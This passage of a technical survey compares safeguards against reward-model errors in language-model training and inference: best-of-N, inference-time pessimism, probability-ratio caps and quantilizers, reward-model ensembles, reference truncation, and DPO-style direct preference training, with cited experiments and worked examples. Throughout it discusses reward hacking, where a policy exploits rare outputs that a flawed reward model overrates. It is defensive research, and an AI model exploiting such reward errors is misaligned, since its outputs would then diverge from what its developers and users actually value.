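| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | +4% | −12% | +10% | −20% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +25% | +22% | +46% | +47% |
| Llama, 3 billion | +57% | +58% | +130% | +133% |
| ArmoRM | +53% | +64% | +91% | +102% |

The tests cover 44 combinations of model, task and reward model, across four reference models. Inference-Time Pessimism had the higher average in 28, best-of-N had it in 15, and they tied in one. Most of the differences are within the margin of error.

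The results depend on the reward model. With OASST, the weakest reward model, best-of-N was less accurate than the reference model in 9 of 11 cases, and the new method never did worse than best-of-N. With the two largest reward models, best-of-N did better than the new method in 14 of 22 cases. Its lead was clearest with ArmoRM on GSM8K, where the gap of 10 percentage points in relative accuracy is about six times either method's standard error.

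Best-of-N probably did well partly because every answer was either right or wrong. Pessimism can also be too cautious when a reward model has few harmful errors. If the top-scored answers are all correct, spreading probability over lower-scored ones only adds wrong answers.

The theory predicts a larger advantage for the chi-squared penalty in open-ended writing, which would therefore be a better test. An experiment on 128 prompts from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but the results were too noisy to separate the methods. The evidence so far supports using Inference-Time Pessimism to protect against a weak reward model, though it loses some accuracy when the reward model turns out to be strong.

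### Cap the probability ratio

Sriraman and Block object that the only reason to prefer the chi-squared penalty over others is the choice to use squared error for the reward model. They measure performance by win rate, so they limit the probability ratio directly.

Suppose no output can be more than M times as probable as it is under the reference. The policy with the highest average learned score then gives outputs M times their reference probability, starting with the top-scored, until the probabilities sum to 1. This happens when the chosen outputs have a combined reference probability of 1/M, so the policy samples from the top-scored 1/M of the reference's outputs, in their original proportions.

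A developer can approximate this policy by drawing N outputs and picking one at random from the top N/M, rounded up. With M = 100 and N = 1,000, the developer picks from the ten highest-scoring outputs. If N is 100 or less, the method is ordinary best-of-N. A larger N makes the top 1% easier to identify but never raises the ratio above 100.

The win rate lost is at most, up to constant factors, the sum of M × D, where D is the share of misordered pairs; the part of the comparison policy's probability that exceeds the cap; and 1/N. More draws shrink the last term without enlarging the others. When an outside model supplies the opposing answers, the last term becomes √(M/N), so the method may need many more draws. Sriraman and Block support these claims with proofs but no experiments. They expect developers who don't need a method that stays safe at large N to prefer plain best-of-N, because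 M needs tuning just as N does.

With M = 100, at most 100 in a million outputs (0.01%) in the running example are flawed replies, whether their learned score is 1.46 or a million, and the rest are good replies.

A policy that samples from the top 1% has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, a coverage coefficient of 100 and a maximum ratio of 100. Another policy with the same KL divergence could put 38% of its probability on the flawed replies. A policy with the same coverage coefficient could put 1% there, and one with the same maximum ratio could put only 0.01% there.

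The cap's indifference to the size of a score is the basis of an example in which the chi-squared penalty does worse. In one version of it, the reference has three kinds of output:

| Output | Reference probability | True score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 90% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Excellent | 9.99% | 1 | 0.1 |
| Bad | 0.01% | 0 | 1 |

With M = 10, the capped policy samples from the top 10%, so it makes excellent and bad outputs ten times as probable as under the reference model, which raises bad outputs to 0.1%. The chi-squared policy can exclude mediocre outputs only if λ is at least 0. The bad outputs' ratio is then at least ten times that of the excellent ones, because their learned score is ten times as high. At the best β, bad outputs reach 1%. Compared with always returning an excellent output, the chi-squared policy loses about 0.9 percentage points of win rate and the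 capped policy loses 0.1. Sriraman and Block prove that the first loss can be any number of times larger than the second, although both are small in this version.

The cap can do worse when large differences in score are real. Suppose that one output in 1,000 has a true score of 10, the others are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them all correctly. A cap of 100 gives the outputs that score 10 a total of 10% of the policy's probability. A chi-squared policy with the same coverage coefficient gives them about 31%, because the probability it assigns them increases with the size of their lead in score. A cap therefore suits a reward model that ranks outputs more reliably than it estimates the differences between their scores, which is common when the model is trained on comparisons.

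### Quantilizers and unmeasured harm

Earlier work on AI agents also proposed sampling from a top fraction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) introduced Jessica Taylor's proposal for "quantilizers", which she presented at a workshop in 2016. The proposal addresses agents that maximise a measure that omits something their operators care about. For example, a maximiser told to make money on the stock market has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

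A quantilizer ranks the reference's actions by the measure and samples from the top fraction q. It is the capped policy with q = 1/M. Suppose each output y has a cost c(y) that is never negative, which nobody has measured. No output becomes more than 1/q times as probable, so

average cost under the quantilizer = average of (π(y)/ref(y)) × c(y) over the reference's outputs ≤ (1/q) × average cost under the reference

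If the reference causes harm once in a million outputs, sampling from its top 1% causes the same harm at most once in 10,000. This bound holds even if the reward model gives every harmful output its highest score, so a developer can use it to choose q without estimating the reward model's error. The smallest q that keeps the bound within an acceptable rate of harm is the reference's rate divided by the acceptable rate. If the acceptable rate is one in 100,000, q has to be at least 10%.

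The bound applies to whatever the quantilizer samples as a unit. An agent that picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps can multiply the probability of a harmful sequence by 10^10. To limit the factor to 10, it would have to sample and rank complete sequences.

This kind of safety also limits the benefit. Under its assumptions about possible harm, *When to use quantilization* recommends the method when fairly common actions do much better than the average one, and plain imitation of the reference otherwise. The good replies in the running example fit that description because they have a reference probability of 1%. If they occurred only once in a million samples, no q would make them common while keeping equally rare flawed replies rare.

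Every limit on the ratio also fails when the flaw is common. Suppose flawed replies made up 1% of the reference's outputs and still had a learned score of 1.46. They would make up 99% of the KL policy's outputs at β = 0.1, 73% of the chi-squared policy's at β = 0.01, and all of the capped policy's at M = 100. Developers have to find and relabel such errors, which is fairly easy because ordinary samples contain many of them.

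### Combine several reward models

An ensemble changes the score but not the penalty. The developer trains several reward models, scores each output with all of them, and uses the average, the lowest score, or the average minus an amount that grows with the models' disagreement.

Suppose three reward models give the flawed replies 1.46, 1.40 and 0.20. Using the average score, 1.02, reduces their share of the KL policy at β = 0.05 from 50% to about 0.015%. Using the lowest score, 0.20, practically eliminates them. But if all three models give 1.46, neither rule reduces their share.

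Reward models are likely to overrate the same replies when they learned from the same comparisons. Suppose each of five models overrates 10% of unfamiliar kinds of reply. If their errors were independent, all five would overrate one kind in 100,000. If half of each model's errors came from the same gap in the shared data, all five would overrate at least 5% of kinds.

Taking the lowest score also penalises good replies that one model underrates. If three models score the good replies at 1.3, 1.0 and 0.4, using 0.4 cuts those replies' share of the KL policy's outputs at β = 0.2 from 60% to 7%.

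Ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the title of a 2023 paper by Eisenstein, Nagpal and others that Huang and colleagues cite. Sriraman and Block point out that versions of best-of-N that lower uncertain scores have no substantially better guarantee than standard best-of-N. An ensemble is most useful when its members differ in their training data or starting models, and a developer can combine it with a chi-squared penalty or a cap.

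### Truncate the reference

Hard truncation removes some outputs altogether. A developer can restrict each step of generation to the tokens that top-k or top-p sampling would keep under the reference model. The restriction has to apply to a trained policy at deployment as well as in training, so the reference model must run alongside the policy to determine which tokens are allowed.

Truncation works well against gibberish and other strings that contain a very unlikely token, but it doesn't stop a rare reply made of likely tokens. For example, twenty successive choices between two equally likely words produce any particular sequence about once in a million times, but a top-p setting of 0.95 would keep both words at every step. Truncation can also exclude a correct technical term or an unusual but better opening.

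Applying a threshold to the probability of the whole reply would be worse. That probability falls with almost every token, so the threshold would mostly remove long replies, including good ones.

Truncation can even make a surviving flawed reply more common, because the remaining tokens share the probability of the removed ones. Top-p at 0.95 can multiply each token's probability by up to 1/0.95, so a 200-token reply can become up to about 28,500 times as probable. Truncation is therefore best used with one of the other limits, and the developer should measure the reward model's errors on samples from the truncated reference.

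### The options compared

The third column uses flawed replies that occur once in a million reference samples and have a learned score of 1.46. R is the range of the learned scores.

| Safeguard | Largest possible increase in an output's probability | Flawed replies in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | exp(R/β) times | 1% | A high enough score outweighs any rarity |
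| Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.01 | 1 + R/β times | 0.015% | Larger false scores still get more weight |
| Ratio cap or quantilizer, top 1% | 100 times | 0.01% | Ignores real differences within the top 1% |
| Best-of-500 | 500 times | 0.05% | Protection weakens as N grows |
| Lowest score of an ensemble, with KL at β = 0.1 | exp(R/β) times | Almost none if one model scores them low, 1% if all give 1.46 | Reward models can share errors |
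| Truncated reference, with KL at β = 0.1 | exp(R/β) times the truncated probability | None if every flawed reply has an excluded token, otherwise possibly over 1% | Keeps bad replies made of likely tokens |

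## When preferences train the policy directly

The penalties and caps compared so far act on scores from a separate reward model. Many developers skip that model and train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), by Rafailov and colleagues. A policy trained with DPO still has an imperfect learned score, but the score is implicit in the policy's probabilities.

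### The policy's implied score

Rearranging the formula for the reweighted policy gives the score in terms of the two policies' probabilities:

s(y) = β × ln(π(y)/ref(y)) + β × ln Z

The last term cancels between answers to the same prompt. The first term, β × ln(π(y)/ref(y)), is the policy's implied score. DPO puts it into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of a reward model's score. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, the loss is

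ln(1 + exp(−gap)), where gap = β × ln(π(a)/ref(a)) − β × ln(π(b)/ref(b))

Training starts at the reference, where every implied score is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If people choose a over b nine times in ten, the implied score of a should exceed that of b by 2.2. At β = 0.1, the policy's odds of a over b then have to rise by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Over a 200-token reply, that increase averages only 0.11 nats per token.

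Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that DPO gives the same result as finding the best-fitting reward model and reweighting the reference with it, if each policy the developer can train corresponds to one candidate reward model. The earlier thresholds for rare, overrated outputs then apply unchanged, with the implied score in place of the learned score.

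### Answers nobody compared

The loss depends only on differences between answers in the data. Suppose the data contain one pair, in which people preferred A to B, and nobody ever compared C with anything. At β = 0.1, these two policies have the same loss:

| | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.693 | 0 |
| First policy | 64% | 16% | 20% | 0.626 | 0.15 |
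| Second policy | 4% | 1% | 95% | 0.626 | 1.35 |

Both policies make A four times as probable as B, and the loss depends only on that ratio. The KL penalty in the derivation doesn't rule out the second policy, because every policy is the optimum of the penalised objective for its own implied score. The second policy is optimal for a score that puts C 0.39 above A, and no comparison in the data contradicts that score.

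In a real network, training on A and B also changes the probabilities of similar answers, which can help or hurt. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give an example of each. In the helpful one, three answers are equally likely under the reference and have true scores of 1, 5.5 and 10. The middle answer's features are the average of the other two answers' features, so a policy that is linear in those features can work out the third score from comparisons between the first two answers. At β = 1, the best answer rises from 33% to 99%, although nobody compared it, and both compared answers become rarer. (The weights printed in the paper make the uncompared answer the worst one. Swapping them gives the result it describes.)

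The harmful case was a simulation with 500 answers that shared no features, and its comparisons covered only half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, although the data contained no information about their quality.

A fall in the probability of preferred answers is ambiguous. The answers in a real dataset are so improbable that their decline frees almost no probability for other answers. The decline matters because similar answers, which the policy might produce, have probably become less likely too.

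### When the policy reverses the reference's order

Even with a perfect score, a trained policy may produce the worse of two answers more often. Suppose b is more probable than a under the reference, with log odds L = ln(ref(b)/ref(a)), but a has the higher score. By the odds formula, the reweighted policy makes a the more probable answer only if

s(a) − s(b) > β × L

With L = 3, b is about 20 times as probable as a under the reference. At β = 0.1, the score gap has to exceed 0.3 for a to become more probable than b. If the true gap is 0.35 and the learned score is accurate, a becomes 1.65 times as probable as b. If an error of 0.1 shrinks the learned gap to 0.25, b remains more probable than a, by a factor of 1.65.

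An error of that size is hard to detect. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose a 58.7% of the time when the gap is 0.35 and 57.4% of the time when it is 0.3. A developer would need about 6,500 comparisons of this pair to separate these rates by two standard errors. Halving β lowers the required gap to 0.15, which makes the error harmless here, but it also lets rare, overrated answers dominate more easily.

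The implied score does not reflect how the reference ranks the answers. In the example with the error, the implied gap is 0.25, so a still has the higher implied score, but the policy produces b more often. An evaluation would therefore count this pair as correct if it ranked answers by implied score, but wrong if it ranked them by probability.

Neither ranking fully describes what the policy produces. Log probabilities add up over tokens, so a long reply's can easily be 30 nats lower than a short one's. At β = 0.1, the long reply would then need a score more than 3 points higher to become the more probable of the two, which means that people would have to prefer it over 95% of the time. A policy that mostly writes good long replies can still give each of them a lower probability than one poor short reply, because there are so many more long ones.

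### How well trained policies rank answers

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. They compared it with the idealised accuracy that a perfectly trained policy would reach, which they calculated by putting the reference's odds and the share of raters who chose each answer into the odds formula. They tested four public models on AlpacaFarm, a preference dataset with vote shares, and repeated the calculation for a range of β. The table gives the median idealised accuracy.

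| Model | Accuracy by whole-reply probability | Ideal | Accuracy by length-adjusted probability | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The models fall short of the ideal by 19 to 59 percentage points. The ideal is probably too high, because the calculation treats a unanimous vote as near-certainty, which outweighs almost any reference odds, even though a few raters can agree by chance. The models are also several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

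Chen and colleagues prove that a policy ranks a pair correctly only once its DPO loss on that pair falls to ln(1 + exp(−βL)) or below, where L is the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response minus its log-probability for the preferred one. At β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.55 for L = 3 and 0.05 for L = 30. The loss is 0.69 when the policy matches the reference model, so if L is large, training can lower the loss a long way without correcting the order.

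Three models were trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and 1,000 of the training pairs were tracked. At its lowest validation loss, Pythia-2.8B correctly ranked fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had misranked. Most of the improvement came from widening the gap between responses that were already in the right order.

Higher ranking accuracy doesn't always mean better answers, and Chen and colleagues don't recommend it as a measure of quality. In their runs, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the policy was near the reference, but when the policy was further away, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

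More recent work trains on ranked lists. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, raise the implied scores of higher-ranked answers and lower those of the answers below them, with more weight on answers that are further apart in the list. They prove that, with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the implied score never reverses the true order. The policy's probabilities keep that order too if

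β ≤ score gap / reference log odds

for every neighbouring pair that the reference ranks the wrong way round. This is the same condition as before, except that the most difficult pair now sets β for all of them. If one pair has a gap of 0.01 and reference log odds of 10, β can be at most 0.001. Such a small β would leave almost no protection against rare, overrated answers, so choosing β to preserve every ranking would be a mistake.

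In their experiments, five models answered each prompt and a public reward model ranked the answers. The researchers kept only rankings in which neighbouring scores were far apart, which makes the order easier to preserve. All methods in the table trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for the same number of steps. The correlations compare the trained model's length-adjusted probabilities with the target ranking.

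| Training method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.10 |
| DPO extended to ranked lists | 0.11 |
| Best version of the new method | 0.16 |

Even the best version ranked only 57% of pairs correctly, up from 52% before training. Generated answers sometimes improved much more. One version won 95% of comparisons against the untrained 3-billion-parameter Llama model, though only 55% against the 8-billion-parameter one. A policy can evidently improve a lot without getting much better at ranking a fixed list of other models' answers.

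### Global and local coverage

DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, whereas ordinary RLHF also samples from the policy as it changes. Song and colleagues prove that DPO therefore needs a reference model with much wider coverage than RLHF does.

Global coverage means that no policy can make any answer more than C times as probable as it is under the reference. If every policy is possible, the reference must give each answer a probability of at least 1/C. Under global coverage, DPO loses at most about C × √(mean squared error) in the penalised objective, where the error is in the implied score, measured on the reference's answers. This bound is useless for a language model, because the reference can easily give a single 200-token reply a probability of 10^-60 or less, which makes C at least 10^60.

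Without global coverage, a policy can have nearly perfect implied scores on the reference's answers and still be terrible. Suppose the reference gives two answers 50% each and a third answer zero. The first two each have a true score of 0 and an implied score of −0.01. Their errors are equal, so the DPO loss is unaffected. But at β = 0.1 each answer's probability is 50% × exp(−0.1), or 45.2%. The remaining 9.5% goes to the third answer, which makes the KL divergence from the reference infinite.

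With a full softmax, the third answer would have a tiny probability instead of zero. If that probability were 10^−60, the divergence would be about 13 nats. A separate reward model with scores between −1 and 1 could not cause this, because at β = 0.1 it can multiply an answer's probability by at most 485 million.

Local coverage limits the probability ratio only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. If the learned scores lie between −R and R, a policy that exactly optimises the penalised objective has a divergence of at most 2R/β, so coverage up to that divergence is enough for RLHF. The RLHF bound has the same form as DPO's but uses the local C, which is never larger than the global one.

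The local C can still be very large. A policy within 1 nat of the reference can put 9.5% of its probability on a group of outputs to which the reference gives a one-in-a-million chance, which makes C at least 95,000. Song and colleagues acknowledge this problem and don't prove that local coverage is necessary for RLHF.

They also propose a compromise called HyPO, which adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss and estimates that penalty from the current policy's outputs, which don't need labels. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

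| Model and method | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B, HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B, DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B, HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so 69 nats is at least 1.3 nats per token, which is very large for a method derived from a KL-penalised objective. HyPO reduced the divergence but still had a lower win rate than standard reinforcement learning with PPO.

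*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses local coverage in a different training method, ComPO. This method makes small random changes to the model's weights and checks which ones make preferred answers more probable and rejected answers less probable. It then combines the results into an update without calculating the gradient of a preference loss. The aim is to avoid cases where DPO lowers the probability of both answers and raises that of an unwanted one. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes".

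The theoretical online version rejects any update that would take the policy beyond a KL limit. On the penalised objective, the resulting policy falls short of the best policy within the limit by at most C × √(mean squared error). Here C is the local coverage constant, and the error is in the implied score gaps between pairs of the reference model's answers. The KL limit doesn't make C small, so coverage remains a separate assumption. The theorem doesn't cover the practical version, which replaces the limit with smaller steps when a length-adjusted estimate of the divergence is high.

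In offline tests, the researchers used DPO on pairs whose two responses had clearly different probabilities under the reference model, and ComPO on the rest. This raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.6% with DPO alone to 35.8%. Mistral-7B-Instruct's rate also rose, but its win rate on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, fell from 14.4% to 10.5%.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

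The chi-squared penalty can also be part of direct training. Used alone, it can reduce an answer's probability to zero, and then the probability no longer determines the score. Huang and colleagues therefore combine it with a KL penalty. If z is the ratio π(y)/ref(y), the implied score changes from β × ln z to

β × (z + ln z)

Chi-squared preference optimisation uses this score in the DPO loss and clips the score gap between two answers at twice the maximum true score. Because of the extra z, a large increase in probability requires a much larger score gap. For example, suppose β = 0.1, one answer keeps its reference probability, and another scores 1 point higher. The second answer becomes 22,000 times as probable as under the reference with DPO's score, and 8.8 times as probable with the new one.

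Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with four answers. In a version with 1,000 comparisons, an adequate answer has a reference probability of 50% and a true score of 0.5, and a poor one has 49.9% and a score of 0. An excellent answer with a score of 1 and a bad one with a score of 0 have 0.05% each. There is a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. The developer then can't tell which of them is excellent, and may fit a score that has them the wrong way round. With that mistake, the two methods give these policies:

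| Method | β | Adequate answer | Bad rare answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 4% | 96% |
| DPO | 0.15 | 94% | 3% |
| Chi-squared | 0.03 | 99% | 0.8% |

At β = 0.05, DPO lowers the probability of both answers that appear in the data. At its best setting here, β of about 0.15, its true score is 0.03 points lower than that of always giving the adequate answer. The chi-squared version scores 0.004 points lower. Huang and colleagues prove that tuning β can't remove the difference between the two methods in problems of this kind. They also show that a common remedy, adding a reward for keeping the reference's answers probable, fails in a similar example.

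For n comparisons, their general guarantee is, up to constant factors,

regret ≤ A × √(C/n) + β × C + A²/(β × n)

where C is the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy and A depends on the range of scores and the number of candidate policies. This is the earlier chi-squared bound with A/√n in place of the reward model's root-mean-square error. With the best β, regret shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), so four times as many comparisons halve it. DPO's guarantee depends instead on the worst coverage of any candidate policy.

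When true scores run from 0 to R, A contains a factor of exp(2R), which is about 7.4 for R = 1 and 22,000 for R = 5. The factor grows with R because near-unanimous choices contain little information about the size of the gap between two scores.

The new loss still depends only on compared pairs, so it doesn't by itself stop probability from moving to C in the three-answer example. The guarantee assumes that, under every candidate policy, the implied scores of any two answers differ by at most V, including answers nobody compared. Clipping the gaps in the training data doesn't enforce this for pairs outside that data. With V = 2 and β = 0.1, the assumption caps the probability ratio at roughly 20 under the new score and 485 million under DPO's.

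### Checks during training

A developer who trains directly on preferences should record the log probabilities of preferred and rejected answers separately, on pairs held out from training. Because the loss combines the two, it can improve while both fall. If the preferred answers become less probable, the developer needs to find out what the policy produces instead.

That requires sampling fresh outputs, including for prompts unlike those in the data, and having people compare them with the reference's outputs. The implied score helps people choose which outputs to judge first, since it can be computed from just the two models' log probabilities. The most suspicious outputs are those with high implied scores that don't resemble any answer people have already compared.

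The developer should also estimate the KL divergence by averaging ln(π(y)/ref(y)) over the policy's own outputs. Averaging over answers in the dataset can be badly misleading. For the policy that moved 95% of its probability to C, the average over A and B is −3.0, while the true divergence is 1.35 nats. If each log ratio is divided by the output's length, the average no longer estimates the KL divergence and can be negative even when the policy has moved.

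These checks are still needed when the validation loss is falling. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reports a DPO run on Pythia-2.8B in which the win rate began to decline while the test loss was still improving.
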